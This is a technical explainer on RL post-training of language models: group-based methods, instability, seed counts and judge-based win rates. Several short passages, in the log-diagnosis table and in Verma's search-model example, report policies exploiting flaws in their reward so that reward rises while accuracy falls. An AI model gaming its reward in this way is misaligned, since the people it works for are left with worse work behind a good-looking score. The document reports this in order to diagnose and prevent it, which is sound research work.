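If a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and each answer earns either 1 or 0, the chance that all *G* answers in a group earn the same reward is

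*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

Such a group has only zero advantages, so apart from any KL penalty it contributes nothing to the update.

| Chance of a right answer | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

This is why researchers use large groups, and why small models often fail to start learning on hard questions. A question that a large model solves half the time gives a signal in nearly every group of eight. If a small model solves the same question 1% of the time, about 92 groups in 100 contain no correct answer and give no signal.

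The formula also supports Jayadas and colleagues' explanation for the slow start of their exact-match runs. They used five rollouts per question, and the untrained model's accuracy was 0.092. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, at least 60% of groups would have given no signal at the start. The true share was probably higher, because some questions are much harder than average.

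In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 59% of groups of 4, 44% of groups of 8 and 32% of groups of 16 would carry no signal. When groups of 8 were drawn from the recorded attempts, 43% carried no signal, closely matching the formula. On about 11% of the problems, the model was right every time or wrong every time, so a larger group would hardly help.

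Larger groups don't always produce a better model. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics with groups of 4 and 16 rollouts, using two seeds per setting. On MATH-500, a harder set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% with groups of 16 and 73.2% with groups of 4. On GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.8% with groups of 16 and 40.3% with groups of 4. The larger groups need four times as many rollouts per question, so they are worth trying mainly when many small groups provide no training signal.

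Supervised fine-tuning can help more than a larger group, because it raises *p* itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a first run whose reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps. A later search model at first wrote all its queries in the wrong format. It started to learn only after brief fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, with the same reward function.

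### Variants of the update

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is simpler than PPO and requires less computation. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers in its group from the answer's own reward. It has no value function, no clipping and no division by the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO had higher win rates than PPO on every dataset and model they tried.

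*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from GRPO, one of them by answer length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so if a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.0015 in a 400-token one. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones, the policy can drift towards them. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept lengthening answers after the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The same study found the length division in all five open-source PPO programs it examined, so it can also affect runs that don't use GRPO. The division also makes win rates harder to interpret, because a judge may prefer longer answers.

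The other is the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, if one answer in 16 is right, GRPO's update is about half as strong as for an even split, other things being equal, while Dr. GRPO's is about a quarter as strong. Both updates are strongest for evenly split groups. Lambert points out that Dr. GRPO's weaker update has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard question may be just what the policy should learn from. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated question had its own single adjustable number, so, unlike in a language model, learning from one question could not help or harm performance on another.

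*DAPO* (2025) makes four main changes to GRPO, each for a different fault:

- Rollouts can become nearly identical early in training. With a limit of 0.2, clipping stops pushing up a token with probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise freely. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.
- Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong waste part of the batch. *DAPO* discards them and samples more questions until the batch is full.
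- Averaging within each answer gives tokens in long answers too little weight. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group instead.
- A fixed penalty for answers cut off at the length limit can punish sound reasoning. *DAPO* phases the penalty in over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 50. The last change, discarding the uninformative groups, raised it from 42 to 50. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the ones already in place. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding groups removes the hardest questions from training, and proposes sampling more answers to them instead.

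Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) addresses noise in the probability ratios. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that each token's ratio rests on a single sample, and that the resulting errors build up over long answers until training collapses. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips whole answers. For three tokens with ratios of 1.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the answer's ratio is about 1.05. These averages stay close to 1, so the clip limits are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, much narrower than the 0.2 and 0.27 in the GRPO run used for comparison.

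GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model more efficiently than GRPO did. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token and are especially prone to this noise. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same kind with and without weighting by the whole-answer ratio, clipping whole answers in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of the benefit. Neither experiment shows that an ordinary small model writing short answers needs GSPO.

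Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common comparison, skips this loop. In its standard form, it trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better, rather than on new answers from the policy. It raises the better answer's probability relative to the other's, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities and scaling the difference by β.

### The settings

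The learning rate and the number of updates per batch largely determine how much the policy changes before it writes new answers. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, so it affects how often the answers in a group differ. The right maximum answer length depends on both the model and the questions. On the same grade-school problems, Ghosh and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to reason, wrote about 450 to 500 tokens per answer, while the two larger models wrote about 150 to 180.

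The effects in the table are mostly what the mechanics above lead one to expect. (How sensitive real runs are comes in the next section.)

| Setting | Example values | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 in *DeepSeekMath* and *DAPO* | The reward barely rises in the time available | A few unrepresentative batches can damage the policy |
| β | 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0 in *DAPO* | The policy can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward | The policy stays near the starting model and improves little |
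| Clip limit | 0.2, or 0.28 for increases in *DAPO* | Updates stop early, and rare tokens gain probability slowly | Repeated updates on the same answers move the policy too far |
| Group size | 16 in *DAPO*, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* | Many groups carry no signal, and the group mean is noisy | Sampling costs more and adds little on questions of medium difficulty |
| Batch size | 512 questions with 16 answers each in *DAPO* | The choice of questions makes each update noisy | The same number of rollouts pays for fewer rounds of sampling |
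| Temperature | Often 1.0 | Rollouts are nearly identical, so their rewards rarely differ | Many rollouts are incoherent and earn nothing |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath*, 20,480 in *DAPO* | Good answers end before they are complete and score as failures | Sampling is slow, and the policy has room to pad its answers |
| Updates per batch | 1 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO* | Each expensive rollout contributes little | Later updates rely on answers from an outdated policy |

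## Why the training is called unstable, and how many runs a claim needs

The settings in that table interact, and values that work for one model can fail with another. Researchers call the training unstable when a run that was improving breaks down, and also when two runs with the same settings produce models of different quality. They can usually see a breakdown in the training logs, but they can detect variation between runs only by training again. A researcher who trains once therefore cannot tell whether a 60% win rate comes from the method or from a lucky seed.

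### What makes a run unstable

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so small errors can grow. If an update makes the answers worse, the next update is based on those worse answers. If it makes them more alike, the next batch contains fewer alternatives to compare. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so a bad update does not change the examples that follow.

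In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute noise in training to the usual practice of scoring only the finished answer. Under ordinary GRPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer, and each answer received a single score. Every rollout also started from the question alone, which left a lot to chance. Their method starts rollouts partway through an earlier answer, and they argue mathematically that this makes the updates less variable. They report averages over three training runs without the spread, so it is unclear whether separate runs also ended with more similar results.

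A reward that is consistently wrong can do more damage than a noisy one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. This happens because the formula for the ideal policy includes the factor e^(reward/β). If the reward overrates one kind of answer by 0.5, the ideal policy overweights those answers relative to correctly scored ones by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.5 and about 148 when β is 0.1. Real runs usually stop well short of this ideal policy, which limits the damage.

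Training has so many settings that it is hard to find good values by trial and error. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh and colleagues list eleven, from the learning rate to the weights in the reward. Trying three values of each in every combination would take 177,147 runs.

Even with good settings, the rollouts may not come from quite the policy that the update assumes. For speed, most training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another. Both use the same parameters but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the instability to this mismatch, which they attribute to bfloat16 (BF16), the number format that most large-model training now uses. BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16,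 an older format of the same size. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16.

*Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, measured the mismatch in a 4-billion-parameter model. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by 0.0122 in BF16 and by 0.0016 in FP16. If these are typical errors per token, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would add up to about 0.27 over a 500-token answer in BF16. The answer's probability would then be off by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.04 in FP16.

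Earlier remedies corrected the update with another probability ratio, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25% to the compute needed for training. They found that switching from BF16 to FP16 made training more stable with several update methods and model families. The format made little difference when a model was only answering questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on a mathematics test in BF16 and 63.1% in FP16.

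The mismatch does not always ruin a run. In the *Relax* experiment, the reward became positive after about 15 steps in FP16 and 30 in BF16, but the final rewards were within 0.03 of each other.

### Signs of failure in the logs

Most training software records the reward, the KL divergence, the average answer length and the entropy. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each.

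| What the logs show | What may have happened | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence jumps | A few updates moved the policy a long way | Accuracy before and after the jump |
| Entropy falls towards 0 | Rollouts have become nearly identical | The share of groups whose rewards are all equal |
| Entropy keeps rising | The policy's text is becoming random | A sample of rollouts |
| Answers suddenly get much shorter | The policy has stopped reasoning or stopped answering | Accuracy, and the share of questions answered |
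| Answers grow to the length limit | The policy is padding its answers or failing to finish them | The share of answers that hit the limit |
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | The policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward | Each part of the reward separately |
| Reward stays flat | The groups carry no signal, or learning is slow | Equal-reward groups, and accuracy on separate questions |

None of these signs is proof by itself. In Ghosh and colleagues' mathematics runs, the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models moved further from their starting points than the 1.5-billion-parameter model and had occasional KL spikes, but they kept improving on most tests. In the programming runs, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped as its KL divergence rose. The researchers think it had settled on superficial patterns that earned a high reward.

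Shorter answers can also be a good sign. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers shrank from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps, while its accuracy rose. Its entropy later moved between 1.0 and 1.6, about the uncertainty of choosing among three to five equally likely tokens, with no upward or downward trend.

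The most misleading logs are those in which the reward looks healthy. Verma describes a search model whose reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was a sum of several terms, and the model improved on the easy ones, such as avoiding redundant searches, while giving more wrong answers. The repair was to make the extra terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (extra terms)

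The sigmoid function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The extra terms add nothing when the answer's F1 is 0, and count at about 73% of their value when it is 1.

A flat reward is harder to interpret. In Verma's runs, the reward trailed changes in ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are not a reason to stop. A loss of zero may only mean that the rewards within each group were equal in that step. In one mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss was zero on 70% of the steps, and the model learned steadily from the rest. To tell slow learning from failure, researchers need to measure accuracy regularly on questions outside the training set.

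### PPO on models under 500 million parameters

PPO has a particularly poor reputation on very small models. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray looked for the causes in five models of 70 to 410 million parameters. They used datasets of simple stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103), and had the models continue passages rather than answer questions. For each of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, trained a reward model, and ran PPO for 250 steps with 32 rollouts per step. The whole study took about 16 GPU-hours.

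The reward model learned from pairs of texts, without human ratings. Software created the worse text in each pair by cutting a sentence short, shuffling sentences or inserting a continuation from another passage. A high reward therefore mostly means that a text does not look damaged in these ways.

One fault stopped the policy from learning but produced no error message. The researchers trained each model through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes while the original weights stay fixed. In some versions of a common software package, the adapter from supervised fine-tuning becomes untrainable when PPO begins. The run still generates rollouts and computes losses, but the policy never changes. A researcher who missed this would find a win rate of about 50% and might conclude that PPO does not work on small models. Merging the old adapter into the model's weights and attaching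 a new one fixes the problem.

Low precision caused another fault. PPO calculates a probability ratio from the difference between two log-probabilities, and when these are nearly equal, the difference can be mostly rounding error in BF16. In models under 200 million parameters, some ratios exceeded a million during the first steps. For log-probabilities near −10, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. An error of that size would change a ratio by only about 6%, so most of the error presumably built up earlier in the computation. The researchers ran all of PPO in 32-bit precision instead.

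The remaining fault was that the model collapsed into incoherent text when extreme rewards produced very large advantages. The researchers rescaled the rewards and capped them at three standard deviations. They also skipped any small batch whose average probability ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights if an update produced an invalid number.

With these changes, all fifteen runs finished, but the researchers tested the fixes only on the 70-million-parameter model and the stories. Without any fix, the reward did not change. When they unfroze the adapter but used no reference model, the run failed in its first small batch. With all the fixes, the run completed all 250 steps. This is evidence that the fixes prevent crashes, but the model's reward still fell by 0.075.

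### Testing the perplexity rule

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO works on small models when the starting model is fluent and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. They measure fluency by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Their rule is to use PPO only if the starting model's perplexity is under 20. Eight of the fifteen runs met that condition:

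| Model | Text | Starting perplexity | Change in reward | Calculated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Stories | 5.3 | +0.724 | 59.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Stories | 6.5 | +1.355 | 59.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Stories | 7.0 | +0.226 | 53.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | News | 12.7 | −0.001 | 50.0% |
| Pythia-160M | Stories | 13.5 | +0.238 | 52.8% |
| Pythia-410M | News | 16.2 | −0.259 | 45.9% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Wikipedia | 16.7 | +0.272 | 56.5% |
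| SmolLM2-135M | News | 18.8 | −0.194 | 47.1% |

In this study, only runs with a perplexity under 20 made a clear gain. Of the eight runs under that threshold, five gained, one stayed the same and two lost about 0.2. None of the seven runs above it gained more than 0.05, and the worst lost 1.043.

The two losses and the gains of 0.226 and 0.238 are small enough to be chance, given the variation among the 200 test prompts, so only three of the eight runs improved clearly. The type of text also mattered, since none of the five models gained on news, regardless of the model's fluency. A weak reward model for news could explain this, but the rule has no threshold for reward quality. The researchers also derived the threshold of 20 from these same fifteen runs, so new runs would test it more fairly. They present the threshold as specific to these texts and model sizes.

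### A win rate calculated from the training reward

Haque and colleagues calculate the win rates in the table from the reward scores as

Φ(Δ / √(σ²_PPO + σ²_SFT))

where Δ is the change in average reward, the two σ values are the standard deviations of the rewards after and before PPO, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For SmolLM2-360M on stories, this gives

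Φ(0.724 / √(1.89² + 2.25²)) = Φ(0.724 / 2.94) = Φ(0.246) = 59.7%

This is weak evidence of better writing, mainly because the scores came from the same reward model used in PPO training. That model had learned to detect artificial damage to text, and no person or independent judge read the outputs. Word overlap with the original text (ROUGE-1) fell slightly, from 0.355 to 0.335.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both continuations answer the same prompt. If easy prompts raise both scores, the true share of wins will differ from the formula's result. For example, if the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the same averages and standard deviations would give 63%. The researchers had scores for both models on all 200 prompts, so they could have counted the wins directly.

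Each figure comes from a single training run. The confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts, and a second seed might have given a different result.

### GRPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Ghosh and colleagues repeated each run only once, with a second seed. They trained three models, of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, separately on grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming, using groups of 4 or 16 rollouts (4 or 8 for programming). They then tested the models on other benchmarks in the same subject.

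| Training questions | Results that improved on the starting model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 of 72 | 81% |
| Multiple-choice science | 28 of 72 | 39% |
| Programming | 17 of 36 | 47% |

Each result is one model's score on one benchmark, averaged over the two seeds, with one group size and a given number of attempts per question. The mathematics count covers six benchmarks. The same table also includes two harder competition sets, where 15 of 24 results improved, bringing the total to 73 of 96.

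These counts are less precise than they look. All 72 mathematics results come from 12 trained models, so they are not independent. Even a tiny gain counts as an improvement, including one from 31.4% to 31.5% where the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 points.

Some of the gain in mathematics also comes from tidier formatting. In one example, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that the answer was 18 dollars but wrote a garbled final answer that the scoring script read as 1. After training, it wrote 18. This change makes the model more useful but does not show that it reasons better.

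On science questions, the trained models' answers became less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy on one test rose from 40.1% to 41.6% with groups of 16, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in five attempts fell from 68.8% to 63.6%. That share could fall without the model losing knowledge. With four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time, so a model that keeps giving the same answer gets fewer questions right by luck.

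The researchers then tried to improve the weak results by changing settings. On one programming test, training had lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 8.8% to 6.3%. Adapting fewer parts of the model and doubling the reward for correct code raised the score to 11.8%. On a harder programming test, the versions trained with new settings stayed slightly below the starting model. In science, the new settings mostly brought scores back to about where they had started, perhaps because several of the changes limited how far training could move the model.

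Changes to the training settings can help separately but not together. The 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 61.1% of a collection of reasoning puzzles within five attempts, and 58.7% after science training. Adapting only four of its layers during that training raised the score to 62.2%. Adapting fewer parts within each layer gave 61.3%, and a higher β gave 60.2%. All three changes together gave 58.7%, the same as making none of them. Only the score for training without these changes is an average over seeds, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

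Results sometimes differed widely between the two seeds. On GSM-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 16 averaged 20.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the two runs were about 8 points apart. With groups of 4, the average was 19.5%, too close for these runs to show which group size is better.

### A simple recipe that trained steadily

He and colleagues argue that small models do not need elaborate methods to train steadily. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same settings: GRPO with 8 rollouts per question, a right-or-wrong reward, no KL penalty, a constant learning rate of 0.000001, and clip limits of 0.8 and 1.28. They did not tune the settings for either model or change anything during training.

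One model trained for 4,380 steps and the other for 3,440, and neither collapsed. Average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% for the first model and from 56.7% to 64.3% for the second. A rival method with nine training stages had brought the first model to 53.1% using about twice the computation.

The researchers suggest that some instability comes from the techniques meant to fix it. Many papers add a new technique to a method that already contains several, so it is hard to tell whether the new one solves a basic problem or one that an earlier addition caused. When He and colleagues added a length penalty or a more forgiving answer checker to their own recipe, the policy explored less and performed worse.

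Their result shows that training at this size can be stable, but the conditions were favourable. Both models had already learned to reason from larger models' answers, so they solved enough problems to produce a training signal from the start. A fixed check supplied the reward, so there was no reward model or judge to exploit. Each run used 32 GPUs for about 15 days. That is some 11,500 GPU-hours, roughly 700 times as much as Haque and colleagues used for all fifteen of their runs combined. The researchers report only one run per model, so the smooth curves do not show how much a run with a second seed would differ.

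### How much results vary

Some variation appears without any retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample the answers, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on tests of 30 or 40 questions, where one more right answer adds about 3 points. On one such test, the gains from several recent methods for 1.5-billion-parameter models were within the range of scores that the starting model produced by chance. Changing the hardware shifted one model's score by up to 8 points.

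An earlier study recommends averaging at least ten evaluations. He and colleagues averaged 32 answers per question on a 30-question test also used in that study. Their first model, which had the same starting point as many of the study's models, improved from 29.9% to 52.6%, a gain much larger than the variation expected between evaluations. But repeated testing measures only one trained model, so it doesn't show what another training run would produce.

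To measure that, researchers have to train again with new seeds. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, and repeated the training with five seeds. *QLPO* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten answers, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) each include three runs of ordinary GRPO. The table compares the spreads from these three papers with those from Ghosh and colleagues and from Verma.

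| Study | Test | Training seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 0.4 |
| *QLPO*, 7B model | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.5 |
| *QLPO*, 3B model | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Average of seven question sets | 5 | 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | One set of 125 questions | 5 | 2.6 |
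| Verma | Typical figure for the author's own runs | Not given | About 5 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 4B model | One mathematics benchmark, groups of 16 | 2 | 5.6 |

The smallest spreads are for averages over several benchmarks, where chance differences partly cancel out. The spread also depends on what the seed controls. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate items on a screen, and the seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order and the sampling of rollouts. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, and their scores differed by at most 0.9 points. Repeating the supervised fine-tuning as well could have widened the gap. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three supervised fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method.

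Win rates may vary more between runs than accuracy does, though none of the figures here is for a win rate. *QLPO* reports that its 3-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, had an average accuracy of 43.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is less than 2% of the average. Its answers averaged 2,095 tokens with a standard deviation of 245, or about 12%. If a judge prefers longer answers, two equally accurate runs could have quite different win rates.

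### How many runs a claim needs

Comparing two training methods means asking whether the difference between their average scores is larger than chance would produce. If each method has *n* runs and the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

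*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. The table gives this number for each method, with a minimum of 2 because spread cannot be measured from a single run.

| True difference | σ = 5 points | σ = 2 points | σ = 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 point | 393 | 63 | 11 |

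The first column uses Verma's σ of 5 points. With that σ, a 2-point gain from one run, or even three, is not evidence of a better method. Verma notes that most published gains of this size, including many of Verma's own, would fail the test.

A few runs can be enough in search-based question answering, where scores vary less between runs. Ma and colleagues' method averaged 42.8% over five seeds and a competing method averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. By the formula, detecting a gap of 2.4 points takes only two runs of each method. A third method averaged 42.9%, and Ma and colleagues describe it as comparable to theirs. Confirming that difference of 0.1 points would take about 1,000 runs of each.

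*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how a single seed can mislead. It compares GRPO with a variant on competition mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Seed | GRPO, first attempt | Variant, first attempt | Variant's lead within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 3.4 points |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 4.4 points |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 2.3 points |

The paper's main experiment uses seed 42. With that seed, the variant scores a full point higher on the first attempt, but with the other two seeds it scores lower. When the models get 256 attempts, the variant leads with all three seeds, so that claim is much safer than the claim about first attempts.

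The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of scores across separately trained models. The variation in one run's score during training cannot replace it, nor can the error from using a limited number of test questions. An estimate of σ from a few runs is also imprecise. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.8 from five runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 2.3. At 2.3, a 2-point gain needs 22 runs of each method instead of 3.

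Reducing σ can be more efficient than adding runs. Verma found that one set of runs, which stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format, had about a third of the usual spread, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Testing on more questions and sampling several answers to each also help, because they reduce measurement noise in the comparison.

A claim about a win rate against a fixed opponent needs about half as many runs, because only the trained model varies. The formula becomes 8 × (σ/δ)², where δ is the distance from 50%. With a σ of 5 points, distinguishing an average win rate of 60% from 50% takes 2 runs, 55% takes 8 and 52% takes 50. The figure of 2 runs is too low, since two runs give almost no information about σ.

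A researcher who can do only one training run can still measure the resulting model's win rate accurately. That is enough to decide whether to use that model, but showing that the training method works requires repeated runs.

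## Comparing the answers and computing the win rate

Besides the trained model, a win rate depends on the opponent, how both models generate their answers, the judge's instructions, and the rules for ties and answer order. Changing any of these can move the same model's win rate by several percentage points.

### The comparison model

| Opponent | What a win rate above 50% suggests | What it leaves open |
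|---|---|---|
| The model before any fine-tuning | All the training stages together improved the answers | Which stage helped, and whether the answers are good |
| The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version | Reinforcement learning added something | Whether the answers are good |
| The same model trained with another method | The new method works better on these questions | Whether either method is useful |
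| A larger model | The small model can compete with it | Whether training is the reason |
| Fixed reference answers | The model beats a known standard | Whether training is the reason |

A win over the starting model does not measure absolute quality. In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to make decisions by scoring options against weighted criteria. A judge compared their answers with those of untuned models on 100 questions. The tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model won 98 times against its starting model, but only 12 times against the untuned 27-billion-parameter model. It did all the required arithmetic correctly on 2 of the 100 questions. The training was supervised, but the same caution applies to reinforcement learning.

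The starting model's quality also limits comparisons between model sizes. Jansen's 27-billion-parameter model won only 61 times against its own starting model, but its untuned answers were already much harder to beat than the smallest model's, so the result doesn't mean it learned less.

If the opponent is a larger model, a researcher also has to test the starting model against it and attribute only the difference in win rates to training. This works poorly if the larger model nearly always wins. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult requests. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Very weak opponents caused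 the same problem by losing too often. The choice of opponent affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mid-strength opponent to rank many models, but comparing directly against a natural baseline when one exists. When testing whether reinforcement learning helped, that baseline is the SFT model.

With fixed reference answers, the judge compares every trained model's answers with the same stored texts. This avoids running a second model to generate answers for comparison and removes one source of variation. Two papers' win rates against the same reference answers are comparable only if the judge, its prompt and the scoring rules also match.

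### Temperature and length limit

Both models need sensible settings for generating answers, and the same settings may not suit both. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after training. Training appeared to raise accuracy from 34.0% to 35.3% at a temperature of 0.6, but to lower it from 38.1% to 36.7% at 1.0. Testing at only one of these temperatures would have shown either a small gain or a small loss.

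A fairer test gives the starting model its own best settings. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) tried many sampling settings on the starting models and compared the best results with those of the trained models. A 4-billion-parameter model still gained 5.8 points from training, so better sampling alone could not explain the improvement. Researchers should tune these settings on questions separate from the test set.

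The length limit can also favour one model. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of answers that reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens from 22.6% to 6.5%. Part of a trained model's advantage may therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. This helps users who face the same limit, but it is not evidence of better reasoning. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would separate this benefit from any improvement in reasoning.

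Judges score unfinished answers inconsistently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared scores for truncated and complete answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. All five judges gave the truncated answers lower marks for following instructions, but one gave them slightly higher marks for completeness.

Researchers should record answer length even when nothing is cut off. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter medical model won 75.3% of comparisons with its starting model, but only 59.5% where the two answers were of similar length. (The next sections but one cover judges' preference for length and how to correct for it.)

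### The judge's instructions

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the two answers, the criteria and the required form of the verdict. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much the prompt's wording matters. For 500 Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, with each pair shown in both orders. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and converted them to a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are tied.

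GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three runs with identical instructions. Between any two runs, the verdict of win, tie or loss changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts, although the judge's temperature was zero. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. A win rate can therefore be stable enough to compare two models even when the individual verdicts are too unstable to use as training labels.

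Changing the criteria to put accuracy first altered 26.9% of outcomes but moved the score by only half a point. Asking for the verdict alone, without reasoning, lowered the average score from 53.5 to 49.4, which put GPT-4.1 mini just behind o3-mini instead of ahead. That prompt also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

The judge can also check both answers against a reference answer. With the standard Arena-Hard prompt, the judge writes its own before comparing. This may help on questions the judge can solve, but if its solution is wrong, it may mark down the better answer. A reference answer from a reliable source avoids that problem for factual questions. For open-ended questions, however, the judge may reward similarity to the reference and penalise different answers that are just as good.

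### Whether to allow ties

A judge that must choose will name a winner even when the two answers are equivalent. Allowing ties avoids this, but how often the judge declares one depends heavily on the scoring method and the prompt's wording. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 called a tie on 3.9% of pairs when it compared two answers directly, but gave equal scores to about two thirds of pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. In Yorke's experiment, the verdict-only prompt raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

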